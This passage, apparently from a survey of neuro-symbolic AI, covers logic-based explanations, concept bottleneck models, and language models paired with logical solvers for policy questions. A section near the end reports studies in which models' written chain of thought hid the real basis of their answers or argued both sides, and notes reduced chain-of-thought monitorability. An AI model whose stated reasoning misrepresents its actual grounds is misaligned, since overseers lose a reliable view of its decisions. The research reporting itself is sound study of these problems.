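Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is how true the rule is in case *i*, and *p* controls the strictness. If the car obeys its rule perfectly in nine frames and breaks it completely in the tenth, the rule's overall truth is 0.90 for *p* = 1, 0.68 for *p* = 2 and 0.21 for *p* = 10. An auditor who sees only the 0.90 can't tell whether the car ran one red light or broke the rule slightly in all ten frames.

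Abductive learning treats both facts and rules as either true or false. Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to facts that would explain it. Suppose a careful driver stopped, but the extractor found neither a red light nor a pedestrian. Three corrections would fit the rule: a red light, a pedestrian, or both. The system picks one, perhaps the one with the highest score from the extractor, and trains the extractor on it as if a person had supplied the label. Marra and colleagues point out that training therefore needs calculus only for the network, so the logical part doesn't have to be differentiable. They also describe EM-NeSy, a 2026 method that trains on probabilities instead of a single chosen correction. In the original frame, its labels after a stop would be about 0.98 for the red light and 0.22 for the pedestrian.

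The designs differ most in what someone can inspect at the moment of a decision:

| Design | Role of the rule in training | What one can inspect at decision time | Risk for the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic logic | Turns concept probabilities into the probability of the right decision | Concept probabilities, the rule, and the derivations with their probabilities | One derivation may cover only part of the support |
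| Semantic loss | Penalises outputs that break the rule | The network's outputs | The rule took no part in the decision |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Supplies a degree of truth to maximise | Truth degrees of the concepts, and of any rule that someone evaluates | The score depends on the operators and the wording |
| Abductive learning | Supplies corrected concept labels | True-or-false concepts and the rule | The extractor's doubts disappear unless the log keeps them |

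The entry for Logic Tensor Networks depends on how the developers build the car. If a network outputs "stop" directly and the developers used the rule only to train it, the rule influenced the decision but didn't produce it, as with semantic loss.

### What exact answers cost

Every yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations, so twenty concepts allow about a million and fifty allow about 10<sup>15</sup>. Exact inference, which calculates the full sum, is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Every known method for counting them takes exponential time in the worst case. *NeuPSL* (2022) makes the same point about ProbLog programs, on which DeepProbLog is based.

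The difficulty of the calculation depends less on the number of concepts than on how the rules connect them. If the car had to stop for any of fifty independent hazards, it could multiply the probabilities that each one is absent and subtract the result from 1. The calculation becomes hard when the same concepts interact in many ways within the rules. Compilation helps because evaluating a circuit takes time proportional only to its size, and the car could reuse its circuit for every frame. But the circuit can grow exponentially with the size of the formula, until the program runs out of memory or time.

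The usual solution is to approximate the probability. Scallop, another system that combines networks with logic programs, can keep only the *k* most likely proofs of a decision. In the frame where both concepts had probability 0.4, keeping one proof would give "stop" a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.64, so a car that brakes only when this probability is above 0.5 would keep driving. Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026) object in *DPNL* that limiting the number of proofs does not limit the error, which depends on the probability of the discarded proofs. A third system, A-NeSI, trains neural networks to approximate the calculation. It is very fast but gives no certified bounds on the error.

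DPNL, a method that Valentin and colleagues published in October 2026, splits the combinations into groups and tries to settle each group as a whole. A procedure checks whether all the combinations in a group lead to the decision, none do, or the question is still open. For the car, DPNL might first split on the red light. All combinations with a red light lead to "stop", so it adds 0.9 to the probability of "stop" without considering the pedestrian. It then has to split the remaining 0.1 by whether there is a pedestrian, which gives 0.02 for "stop" and 0.08 for "go".

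It can also stop early. After the first split, the bounds on the probability of "stop" are 0.9 and 1, which is enough for the car to brake. Bounds are better for an explanation than an estimate of unknown quality, because the log can include a minimum that is certain to hold for the given concept probabilities. They don't cover mistakes by the extractor, so if it confidently mistook a shop sign for a red light, the error would go unnoticed.

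Valentin and colleagues tested DPNL on sums of two handwritten numbers. With two-digit numbers, DPNL and DeepProbLog were both 91% accurate, but DPNL's reasoning took 0.03 seconds per example and DeepProbLog's took 0.48. DeepProbLog timed out on three-digit numbers, while exact DPNL handled up to four digits, where it was 83% accurate and took 6.1 seconds per example. A version of DPNL that stops at a time limit was almost as accurate and took 0.27 seconds.

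With eight digits, only this time-limited version of DPNL finished. It averaged 72% accuracy, compared with about 70% for A-NeSI, but its standard deviation across runs was 26 percentage points, so the difference is weak evidence that it is more accurate. A-NeSI was also more than fifty times faster. Its poor results on shorter numbers (at best 66% with four digits) are partly due to a short training schedule, since its developers had reported 93% after much longer training.

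Another test involved identifying 11 plant species from photographs of leaves, using a fixed decision tree over margin, shape and texture. Exact DPNL reached 81% accuracy in about ten minutes, while DeepProbLog reached 43% in just over an hour. The time difference is believable, but the accuracy difference is puzzling because exact methods should compute the same probabilities from the same concepts and tree. The accuracy difference probably comes from how the programs were set up or trained, so it isn't good evidence that DPNL reasons better.

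Approximate probabilities are often good enough for training. With four-digit numbers, accuracy dropped only when the permitted error in the probability reached about 0.4. An individual braking decision would need much tighter bounds, and Marra and colleagues expect checks during use to require more computation than training does.

### Comparing the frameworks

Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, wrote programs for the same four tasks in DeepProbLog, Scallop and DomiKnowS. DomiKnowS treats rules as constraints and can use an optimisation solver to make the final predictions obey them. The tasks were adding two single digits, testing statements about three people and three places, testing conditions on two lists of numbers, and answering the question "Is there a red shape above a blue circle?" for simple drawings. Each cell gives the training time and testing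 time in milliseconds per example, then the memory in megabytes, averaged over five runs:

| Task | DeepProbLog | Scallop | DomiKnowS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sum | 5.84 / 3.24 / 740 | 6.50 / 2.35 / 581 | 37.7 / 2.34 / 574 |
| People and places | 20.7 / 20.5 / 3,767 | 1.50 / 1.05 / 297 | 14.9 / 14.3 / 577 |
| Lists of numbers | 5.54 / 5.07 / 1,588 | 0.95 / 0.22 / 345 | 77.5 / 69.6 / 1,039 |
| Shapes | 755 / 364 / 1,346 | 13.2 / 22.7 / 768 | 81.0 / 60.5 / 1,413 |

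LEFT, a system built for answering questions about images, was also tested on the shapes task. It was the fastest, at 6.19 ms for training and 3.44 ms for testing.

In Sinha and colleagues' figures, DeepProbLog trains faster than Scallop only on the digit sum, although they remark that it is slightly faster in practice. On the other tasks, Scallop trains between 6 and 57 times faster. The comparison doesn't report accuracy, so a developer can't tell whether the faster system is less accurate. The times also partly reflect how the researchers wrote each program. For the lists of numbers, the DeepProbLog version defines eight separate queries, while the Scallop version uses one general formula. The tasks are too small to show how the systems scale. DeepProbLog handles single digits in a few milliseconds here, but it failed at three-digit numbers in Valentin and colleagues' tests.

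### Choosing a design

If someone will have to account for individual decisions, the system must use the rule to make them. Semantic loss therefore cannot be the car's only safeguard, because the accident investigator would find no derivation in the log. Semantic loss makes more sense where the aim is to train a better network and nobody will ask why it gave a particular output.

When the extractor is often unsure, probabilistic logic is the natural choice because it keeps track of the uncertainties and shows how they combine. Developers should start with exact inference and test whether it is fast enough on their real rules. If it isn't, a method with certified bounds is better for decisions that someone may challenge. Logic Tensor Networks suit large sets of rules about matters of degree, as long as nobody presents their scores as probabilities. Abductive learning fits best where a good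 logical solver already exists and the concepts are clearly true or false.

The available labels also affect the choice. DomiKnowS lets developers train each concept on its own labels along with the final decision, so a team that has labelled some of its traffic lights can use those labels directly. Sinha and colleagues report that they could not train the two statements about people and places on separate labels in DeepProbLog, because the framework does not support several queries at once.

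Keeping rules explicit also helps when they are likely to change. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, the car later gets a new rule that lets it pass a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. Developers can add this with a small edit to the program if the rules are explicit, but they have to retrain the network if they used semantic loss. The edit is safe only if the symbol "pedestrian" really refers to pedestrians, because a red light alone no longer stops the car in an emergency.

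The clearest sign of a bad choice is a rule that held throughout training but fails in use. Developers can check for this by counting the frames in which the network gives "red light" a high probability and "stop" a low one. With fuzzy logic, they should also rewrite a few rules in equivalent forms and see whether the scores change. In a probabilistic system, one warning sign is that the reported derivation often covers less than half of the decision's probability. Another is that the computation keeps running out of time while the bounds still lie on both sides of the braking threshold. The car then has to fall back on a default such as braking, and its log should record the timeout as the reason, since no derivation had settled the decision.

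## Learning the concepts and rules from data

The car's rule was easy to write because traffic law already contains it, but many other decisions have no written rule to draw on. A birdwatcher may recognise a black-billed cuckoo at once, yet be unable to write down conditions that separate it from 199 other species. In such cases, developers can keep the named concepts, which people can label, and let a program learn from examples how those concepts lead to the decision.

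### A decision that may use only named concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) combines a concept extractor *g* with a learned predictor *f* that turns the concept values into a decision, so the output for an input *x* is *f*(*g*(*x*)). People label the training examples with the concepts as well as the right answer. The predictor never receives the image, and this bottleneck lets a person correct the model in the middle of a decision.

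Suppose a hospital model reads a chest X-ray and the admission notes, and has learned the rule "refer if opacity and fever", where an opacity is a pale patch on the image of the lung. For one patient, the model gives opacity 0.4 and fever 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, only fever counts as present, so the model doesn't refer the patient. A radiologist notices a faint patch that the model missed and sets opacity to 1. Both conditions now hold, so the model refers the patient, with no change to its rule or weights. This kind of correction is called an intervention. It also provides a contrastive explanation, because it shows that the model would have referred the patient if it had found an opacity. Raising fever from 0.9 to 1 wouldn't have changed the decision, since fever already counted as present.

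Interventions work only if the predictor bases its decision on the concepts alone. Some networks predict concepts as a side task, so editing those concepts has no effect on the decision. If the predictor receives the image as well as the concepts, it may still rely on the pixels after the radiologist has overruled a concept.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on grading arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. They trained the two parts in several ways. In independent training, the extractor and the predictor learn separately, and the predictor learns from the true concept labels. In joint training, the two are trained together to minimise the error on the decision plus the error on the concepts multiplied by a weight, λ. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models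 were at least as accurate as an ordinary network. On the birds, the ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the photographs, the joint model 19.9% and the independent model 24.0%.

To simulate a helpful expert, the researchers then replaced predicted concepts with the labelled ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. On the bird task, accuracy didn't rise much until they had corrected several groups of concepts, partly because they picked the groups at random. Real experts make mistakes and have little time. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes artificial test data for these models, therefore limits how many concepts a user may correct and applies the same limit to every design it compares.

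Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. When a photograph hides a bird's belly, the extractor can report the labelled belly colour only by first recognising the species, or something close to it. The explanation would then present the belly colour as a reason for identifying the species, even though the network had used the species to infer the colour.

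A bottleneck shows which concept values went into the decision, but the predictor may still be unreadable. In the knee example, the predictor was a small three-layer neural network. Someone who wants a rule has to extract it from the predictor or replace the predictor with one made of rules.

### Reading a formula off a network

In *Logic Explained Networks*, Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) extract the rule from the predictor, a neural network that takes concept values between 0 and 1 and predicts the decision. During training, a penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them towards zero. The program then removes weak connections so that each output depends on only a few concepts.

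The program extracts the formula after training. It runs the data through the network and rounds every concept value and every output to 0 or 1, usually at 0.5. This produces a truth table. Each row with output 1 becomes an "and" statement, and the program joins these statements with "or". For a network that has learned "exactly one of A and B", the inputs (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3) give the rows "(not A) and B" and "A and (not B)". Joining them with "or" gives the right formula.

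The formula only describes the network, which still makes every prediction from the unrounded values. Suppose the network refers the patient with opacity 0.4 and fever 0.9, but not another with opacity 0.1 and fever 0.9. Both round to "fever, no opacity", so the formula gives them the same result and must disagree with the network about one of them. Developers can measure how often this happens by running the formula on test cases and counting its disagreements with the network.

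Making a network readable can also reduce its accuracy, as Ciravegna and colleagues acknowledge for the version of their method that gives every unit its own formula, where they suggest between two and nine inputs per unit. Another version removes only whole concepts from the input and does not constrain the rest of the network. The most accurate version leaves the network intact and selects concepts separately for each example, but its explanation of one case may not hold for others in the same class. In *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) use a criterion from information theory to select the concepts. In four case studies, they report short formulas and accuracy similar to that of unreadable networks.

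A formula that only describes a network can still expose a serious fault. Ciravegna and colleagues give the example "snow and tree, if and only if wolf", from which a developer would see at once that the network had learned to recognise wolves by the snow and trees common to their training photographs.

### Composing a rule for each case

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner, which uses the rule to make the prediction. For each concept, its extractor produces a truth value between 0 and 1 and an embedding, a list of numbers that can hold much more detail but has no readable meaning. For each class, two small networks take the embeddings as input. One determines whether a concept belongs in the rule, and the other determines whether it appears plainly or with "not". For a banana, they might produce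 "yellow and not round" and leave out "soft".

The system then applies this rule to the truth values alone. Its score for a class is

$$\hat{y} = \min_i \, \max(1 - r_i,\; \ell_i)$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the relevance of concept *i*, and *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is the truth value of the concept or of its negation. A concept with relevance 0 contributes 1 and so can't lower the minimum. With the rule "opacity and fever", the patient's score is the smaller of 0.4 and 0.9, which is 0.4. If opacity becomes 1 and the rule stays the same, the score is 0.9.

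To print a rule in ordinary logic, the system rounds the relevances and signs. On test problems with known rules, the rounded rules that Barbiero and colleagues list disagreed with the originals in at most 0.02% of cases. When adding two handwritten digits, the system was right 97.4% of the time, compared with 97.2% for DeepProbLog and 98.0% for Logic Tensor Networks, which were both given the rules of addition. The system had to learn both the digits and the rules without digit labels, which leaves more room for reasoning shortcuts. The rules it printed for this task were correct, such as "9 and 8, or 8 and 9" for a sum of 17.

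The drawback is that the system composes a new rule for every input. For a patient with fever and no opacity, the rule "fever" leads to a referral and the rule "fever and opacity" doesn't. Either derivation would be faithful to the last step, but the reason for choosing one rule over the other lies in the embeddings, which nobody can read. In two of the tests, the truth values lacked information that the task required, yet the Deep Concept Reasoner still beat readable competitors by up to about 25 percentage points on a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases. The missing information must have come from the embeddings, which can affect the prediction only through the choice of rule.

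A global explanation is harder to get. The program can join all the rules from the training data with "or", but Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not match the model's reasoning exactly. *CLMN* (2025), which applies a similar pair of networks to text, predicts that a classifier relying on the rules alone would perform badly.

### Building the network out of "and" and "or"

Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, avoid separate rule-writing networks. Each unit in their network is itself an "and" or an "or". Its weights lie between −1 and 1. In an "and" unit, a weight of 1 makes a concept a condition of the rule, −1 makes its absence a condition, and 0 leaves it out. With positive weights *a<sub>i</sub>* and concept values *c<sub>i</sub>*, an "and" unit computes

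$$\prod_i \bigl(1 - a_i(1 - c_i)\bigr)$$

apart from a factor for conditions that the data don't record. If opacity and fever both have weight 1, the patient scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If opacity has weight 0.5, the score is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and nobody can say whether opacity is a condition or not.

After training, the program turns the weights into whole numbers. It takes them one at a time, tries 0 and either 1 or −1, and keeps whichever gives the smaller error on the training data. It then readjusts the remaining numbers, such as the cut-off for a blood value, and deletes conditions that don't help. The resulting rules are both the model and its explanation, so the same rules account for every case.

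Perreault and colleagues compared their networks with the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which adds up weighted rules in its last layer, and with XGBoost, an accurate method without readable rules. The scores are F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms:

| Data | Neural Logic Network: F1 (rules) | RRL: F1 (rules) | XGBoost: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 (8) | 100 (314) | 99.9 |
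| Chess endgame | 99.3 (9) | 99.5 (462) | 99.3 |
| Monk's second problem (a logic puzzle) | 79.2 (19) | 95.3 (101) | 87.9 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1 (7) | 98.9 (35) | 99.0 |
| Census income | 65.4 (69) | 80.3 (2,855) | 70.5 |

The Neural Logic Network recovered exactly the eight winning lines from finished games of tic-tac-toe. It lost a lot of accuracy on data that no short set of rules fits, such as the census records. RRL's ten-point lead over XGBoost on the census data is surprisingly large and may partly reflect a difference in scoring. The logic puzzle has rules, but the Neural Logic Network found only about half of them, so weak training is also part of the problem.

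A readable rule can still describe the world poorly. Perreault and colleagues obtained four rules from the records of 400 people that correctly classified each person as having chronic kidney disease or not. One rule is "if the patient has diabetes, then chronic kidney disease". It fits this sample but would be wrong in a clinic, because many people with diabetes don't have the disease. The researchers warn against taking the perfect score as proof. The rules can also differ from run to run. In one trial, the network replaced the two diagonal lines of tic-tac-toe with "no O on this diagonal", which works equally well on finished games, but a reader would learn something different from it.

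The method works on tables, so a hospital that wanted to use it for X-rays would need a concept extractor in front of it.

### When concept values carry hidden information

Leakage occurs when soft concept values carry information about the decision that the concept itself doesn't contain. Suppose a hundred X-rays all show an opacity, and half of them come from patients who need a referral. In joint training, an extractor could learn to output 0.7 for that half and 0.6 for the rest, perhaps because it has picked up the patients' age from their bones. A reader would take both values to mean that an opacity is present, but a predictor that distinguishes them gets every decision right, and the explanation never mentions age.

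One way to measure it is to compare how much the predicted concepts *ĉ* and the true concepts *c* reveal about the right decision *y*:

$$\text{leakage} = I(\hat{c}; y) - I(c; y)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In the example, the true concept is always "yes" and reveals 0 bits, while the soft values reveal 1 bit, so the leakage is 1 bit. Researchers can test for leakage by training one predictor on the soft values and another on the true concept labels, and seeing whether the first does better. If it doesn't, there may still be leakage, because the extractor's ordinary mistakes lower the first predictor's accuracy and can hide the gain.

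Leakage doesn't require joint training. In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues described a network with only two concepts, whether a handwritten digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. For the other eight digits, both answers are "no", yet a predictor could use the soft values to tell odd from even clearly better than chance.

Interventions can reveal the problem. A radiologist who changes 0.6 to 1 erases the code that the predictor relies on. Koh and colleagues trained a knee model with very little weight on the concepts. Its error went up slightly when they replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones. They didn't measure leakage, but the result shows that the model's concept values no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

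The obvious remedy is to use hard concepts, rounding each value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the predictor. In the example, this removes the hidden bit, so the predictor can only guess. Koh and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost. On the birds, the independent model, whose predictor had learned from yes-or-no labels, had an error rate about four percentage points higher than the joint model's. A milder restriction, converting the joint model's unbounded concept scores into probabilities, raised its error from 19.9% to 22.4% but made interventions work better. On the knees, independent training reduced accuracy very little, because doctors use those ten concepts to assign the grade and little relevant information lay outside them. A large loss of accuracy from hard concepts therefore suggests that the list of concepts is incomplete. Adding a missing concept such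 as age is better than letting the predictor use information about it hidden in the values of other concepts.

### Correcting a model through its concepts

A model with clean concepts can still learn the wrong rule if its training data contain a misleading pattern. Wolfgang Stammer, Patrick Schramowski and Kristian Kersting tested a way to repair this in 2021. Their CLEVR-Hans images are computer-generated scenes of simple solids, named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's body language. One of the three classes consists of scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training images but can be any colour in the test images.

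The researchers compared an ordinary image network with a two-stage system that first lists each object's shape, size, colour and material, then classifies the scene from the list. The second stage was also a neural network, so the system had concepts but no readable rule. Both were about 99% accurate on new images with the same misleading pattern. On the test images, accuracy fell to about 70% for the image network and about 82% for the two-stage system.

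The researchers then retrained both systems with corrections to their explanations. For the image network, they marked the pixels that it should rely on. Its accuracy barely rose, to about 71%, because a cube's colour occupies the same pixels as its shape. They told the two-stage system to ignore colour for this class, and its accuracy rose to about 91%. This is strong evidence that people can correct a system more effectively with concepts than with highlighted pixels, at least for faults that concepts can express. But the researchers had planted the fault themselves, and a real user would have to discover it first.

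Sometimes a bottleneck helps without any correction. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto one type of background for training and switched the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network was wrong 63% of the time and the joint bottleneck model 48%, which is still far too high to rely on. Different species share concepts such as black wings, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds during training.

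*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) later tested a model that uses a written caption as the bottleneck and a text classifier to predict the class from that caption. For images from the 20 classes the model most often got wrong, the researchers added one typical concept of the correct class to the caption. Accuracy on a set of flower photographs rose from 60.6% to 72.8%, and gains across data sets ranged from 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points. The classifier clearly responds to the caption's content. But the researchers used the correct answer to choose the added concept, so the gains don't show how well a user who didn't know the answer would do, or whether the original captions were accurate.

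### Concepts that nobody has labelled

Labeling ten concepts in each of the 36,369 knee X-rays requires more than 360,000 labels, so developers would like to automate the work. In label-free concept bottleneck models, a language model typically proposes the concepts, for example by listing visible features of each bird species. A vision-language model, which has learned to match images with text, then scores how well each image fits each concept. These scores replace human labels.

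Marra and colleagues caution that such a model may inherit mismatches in meaning from the pretrained models as well as useful knowledge. For example, a language model asked for signs of pneumonia would probably include fever. An X-ray can't show fever, but the vision-language model will still return a score for the word. If that score happens to correlate with the diagnosis, "fever" can end up in a learned rule even though the score isn't based on the patient's temperature.

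In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), Debole, Barbiero and colleagues tested several of these systems. They found that labels from vision-language models can differ considerably from experts' labels, depending on the task, and that concept accuracy was not strongly correlated with other measures of concept quality. High concept accuracy is therefore not enough to show that the concepts' names can be trusted.

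*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) argues that a single bottleneck in a language model shows only one cross-section of a computation with many steps, which is too little to trace a bad output to the step that caused it.

A team that cannot label everything can still have experts label a few hundred examples for the concepts that appear in the learned rules. Users will see the names of these concepts in explanations, and the rules usually contain far fewer concepts than the language model proposed.

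## Pairing a language model with a logical solver

A concept bottleneck needs a fixed list of concepts chosen before training, but documents such as refund policies and employment contracts each use different concepts. To answer questions about such texts, developers can have a language model translate them into formal statements, a step researchers call autoformalization. A solver, an ordinary program for logical deduction, then works out what follows from those statements.

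### From a sentence to a proof

Suppose a shop's policy reads, "We refund an item if it comes back unopened within 30 days of delivery, and not otherwise." Ana ordered a headset on 1 March, received it on 10 March and returned it unopened on 5 April. She asks the shop's assistant whether she will get her money back.

The language model translates the policy into a rule:

$$\forall x\,\bigl(\text{Refund}(x) \leftrightarrow \text{Unopened}(x) \land \text{DaysSinceDelivery}(x) \le 30\bigr)$$

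For every item, a refund is due if and only if the item is unopened and was returned within 30 days of delivery. The model also writes down the facts that the headset is unopened and that it was returned 26 days after delivery.

To test whether a refund follows, the solver assumes that no refund is due and looks for a contradiction. Under the rule, Ana must then have opened the headset or taken more than 30 days to return it. The facts rule out both, so the refund follows. The solver also tests the opposite claim in the same way. If neither claim follows, the answer is "uncertain", and if both follow, the statements contradict each other. A template or the language model then puts the derivation into words: "You will get a refund because you returned the headset unopened, 26 days after delivery."

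Now suppose the model makes one mistake and writes "DaysSincePurchase" in the rule. Ana bought the headset 35 days before she returned it, so the solver proves that no refund is due, and the assistant tells her, "You returned the headset 35 days after purchase, and the limit is 30." The proof is valid, but the answer is wrong because the rule misstates the policy. Ana has no reason to object unless she looks up the policy.

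The mistake would be harder to spot if the model had called the symbol just "Days". Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, point out that a formula doesn't determine what its symbols mean, however suggestive their names are. They therefore want a translation to include a labelling, which states each symbol's meaning in ordinary language, and any background rules it relies on. Most systems they survey produce only the formula. (Image-based systems have a similar problem when a concept's name doesn't match what the extractor detects.)

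The choice of symbols also limits what a derivation can explain. In Brunello and colleagues' example, "Every student passed some exam" can be translated using either a relation between students and exams or a single property, "passed some exam". With the single property, no later step can mention which exam a student passed. If the shop's translation combined both conditions into one symbol, "EligibleReturn", Ana would learn only that she gets a refund because her return is eligible, not which conditions it met.

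### Logic-LM and LINC

Two systems from 2023 established the design. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, had a language model translate each problem into one of four formal languages, each with its own solver. They compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. These are their results for GPT-4:

| Test set | Material | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Translations that ran |
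|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | Five-step deductions about fictional characters | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% |
| ProofWriter | Computer-generated facts and rules | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% |
| FOLIO | Problems written by experts | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% |
| LogicalDeduction | Puzzles about the order of objects | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% |
| AR-LSAT | Questions from a law school admission test | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% |

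The paper's abstract reports average gains of 39.2% over plain prompting and 18.4% over chain of thought. The results table shows that these are relative gains, averaged over three models and five test sets. For GPT-4, average accuracy rose from 69.6% with chain of thought to 74.5% with the paper's method, or about five percentage points.

When a grammar error stopped the solver from running a translation, Logic-LM used the chain-of-thought answer instead. This happened on about two-thirds of the law school questions, so most of those answers had no derivation behind them. Pan and colleagues also let the model correct its formulas using the solver's error messages. On FOLIO, this raised the share of translations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the accuracy of those that ran fell slightly, from 80.4% to 79.9%. Error messages can reveal a missing bracket but not a mistranslation, such as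 "purchase" where the formula should have "delivery".

In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) ran a theorem prover on ten translations of each problem and took the most common result. On ProofWriter, GPT-4 reached 98.3% with LINC, 26 percentage points more than with chain of thought, and its accuracy held up as the proofs got longer. On FOLIO, it scored 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% with chain of thought, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two papers therefore have different results on whether a solver helped GPT-4 with expert-written problems. They used different prompts, and Olausson and colleagues removed 22 of the 204 problems because they contained errors.

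LINC often failed because the translation left something out. In one example, the premises were that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. The model didn't write down that Harry is a person, so the prover returned "uncertain". Olausson and colleagues found that LINC missed more true or false conclusions than chain of thought did, but was more often right when it answered "true" or "false". For a shop, a missed conclusion is better than a wrong one, because a member of staff can handle a case marked "uncertain".

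### Newer models need the solver less

*Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) tested leading models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025 on PrOntoQA. The problems took one to three steps and included false statements about the world and irrelevant rules. By June 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect without a solver. Small models, with fewer than 15 billion parameters, did about as well when they only translated the problems and left the deduction to the solver Z3. They were more accurate than the large open model DeepSeek R1 and used roughly a fifth of the computation.

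Developers no longer have much reason to add a solver for accuracy on short puzzles like these, and models have improved since. The results are less informative about a forty-page policy with nested exceptions. The lower cost remains attractive, and the solver still provides a derivation that another program can check.

Stronger models also translate better. Brunello and colleagues conclude that leading reasoning models translate well when given the symbols and their meanings in advance. However, they consider comparisons between methods unreliable because studies define the task differently and the standard test sets contain errors.

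### Derivations that people can read

Answer set programming is a form of logic programming that handles exceptions well. A rule can apply "unless" something is the case, and the program treats the exception as absent if it can't prove it. The system s(CASP) answers a question in this kind of logic and returns a justification tree, which places the reasons for each conclusion underneath it. For Ana, the tree might look like this:

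- A refund is due on the headset, because
  - Ana returned it 26 days after delivery, and 26 is at most 30, and
  - there is no evidence that she opened it.

The programmer supplies the sentence patterns, so this last step doesn't need a language model and can't introduce a new mistranslation. If the warehouse photographed a torn seal but nobody entered it as a fact, the program would still approve the refund, and the words "no evidence" in the tree would show a reviewer which assumption to check.

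A solver can also help when the documents conflict. If one page of the policy allows 30 days and another allows 14, the solver can pick out a group of statements that cannot all be true. The shop then knows which sentences to reconcile.

Some researchers repair a language model's explanations by feeding a theorem prover's error messages back to the model. Brunello and colleagues mention Quan and colleagues (2024) among them. Suppose the model explains, "Ana gets a refund because she returned the headset after 26 days." The prover can't complete the proof, because no premise states that the headset was unopened. The model then adds the missing premise and the prover runs again. But the model may add any premise that completes the proof, even a false one. A repaired explanation is therefore safe only if someone can trace each added premise to a document or a recorded fact.

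### A model's written reasoning

A language model that answers without a solver can also list its reasons, and the list may look much like a derivation. But the model generates those reasons as text, and nothing forces it to follow them when it produces its answer. Sometimes the mismatch is visible, as in one of Olausson and colleagues' examples, where GPT-4 wrote that the premises contained no evidence that platypuses are reptiles, then marked the statement "false" when its reasoning supported "uncertain".

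Other mismatches can't be seen in the text. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. This pushed the models towards A on new questions, but their written reasoning gave other grounds and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Yang argues that editing the steps of a chain of thought is an unreliable way to control a model, since the steps don't faithfully reflect its internal computation. Yang cites studies including *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, in which Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models occasionally answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become less monitorable, meaning that a reader can learn less from it about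 what the model is doing.

Written reasoning is also hard to check by machine, whereas a proof checker can go through a formal derivation in a fraction of a second. To find out whether models had included all the necessary steps, McGinness and Baumgartner had to read 835 responses themselves and write 118 search patterns for the different ways models phrased the same facts and rules.

As with the car, the derivation doesn't explain the neural step before it. If the shop asks why the model wrote "purchase" for "delivery", the model can only generate more written reasoning.

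### A commercial version

Amazon sells a pipeline of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, as part of Bedrock, its service for running language models. *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on financial AI agents, describes the approach behind it. A language model turns a written policy into rules, each with a formal version and an equivalent in ordinary language.

In the version that Amazon released in 2025, the customer uploads a policy document and the service drafts the rules and variables. The customer then has to correct the draft, describe each variable clearly and test the policy on sample questions and answers. The descriptions matter most, because the service relies on them to match a user's words to variables. For example, a variable called "days" needs a description such as "whole days from delivery to the date of return".

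When a chatbot answers a question, the service translates the exchange and checks it against the rules. It can report that the answer follows from the policy, contradicts it, or is consistent with it but depends on further conditions. For the first two results, it also names the rules involved. Other results cover statements that contradict each other, wording with several plausible translations, text with no counterpart in the policy, and problems too complex to solve in time.

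"Valid" here means valid under the customer's formal policy. If the shop approves a rule that counts from the purchase date, the service will confirm that Ana gets no refund. The service doesn't check statements that the policy doesn't cover. Amazon tells customers to use other filters against users who try to manipulate the chatbot with hidden instructions.

### Checking the translation

Back-translation is the easiest check. A model turns the formula back into English, and a person or program compares the result with the original. If the original says "within 30 days of delivery" and the back-translation says "within 30 days of purchase", the error is easy to spot. But if the symbol in the formula is just "Days", the model may add "of delivery" because refund policies often use that wording, which hides the error. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) cautions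 that a match is not always a reliable sign that the first translation was correct. A mismatch is ambiguous too, since the mistake may be in the translation back to English. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, try to find out which step went wrong and repair only that one.

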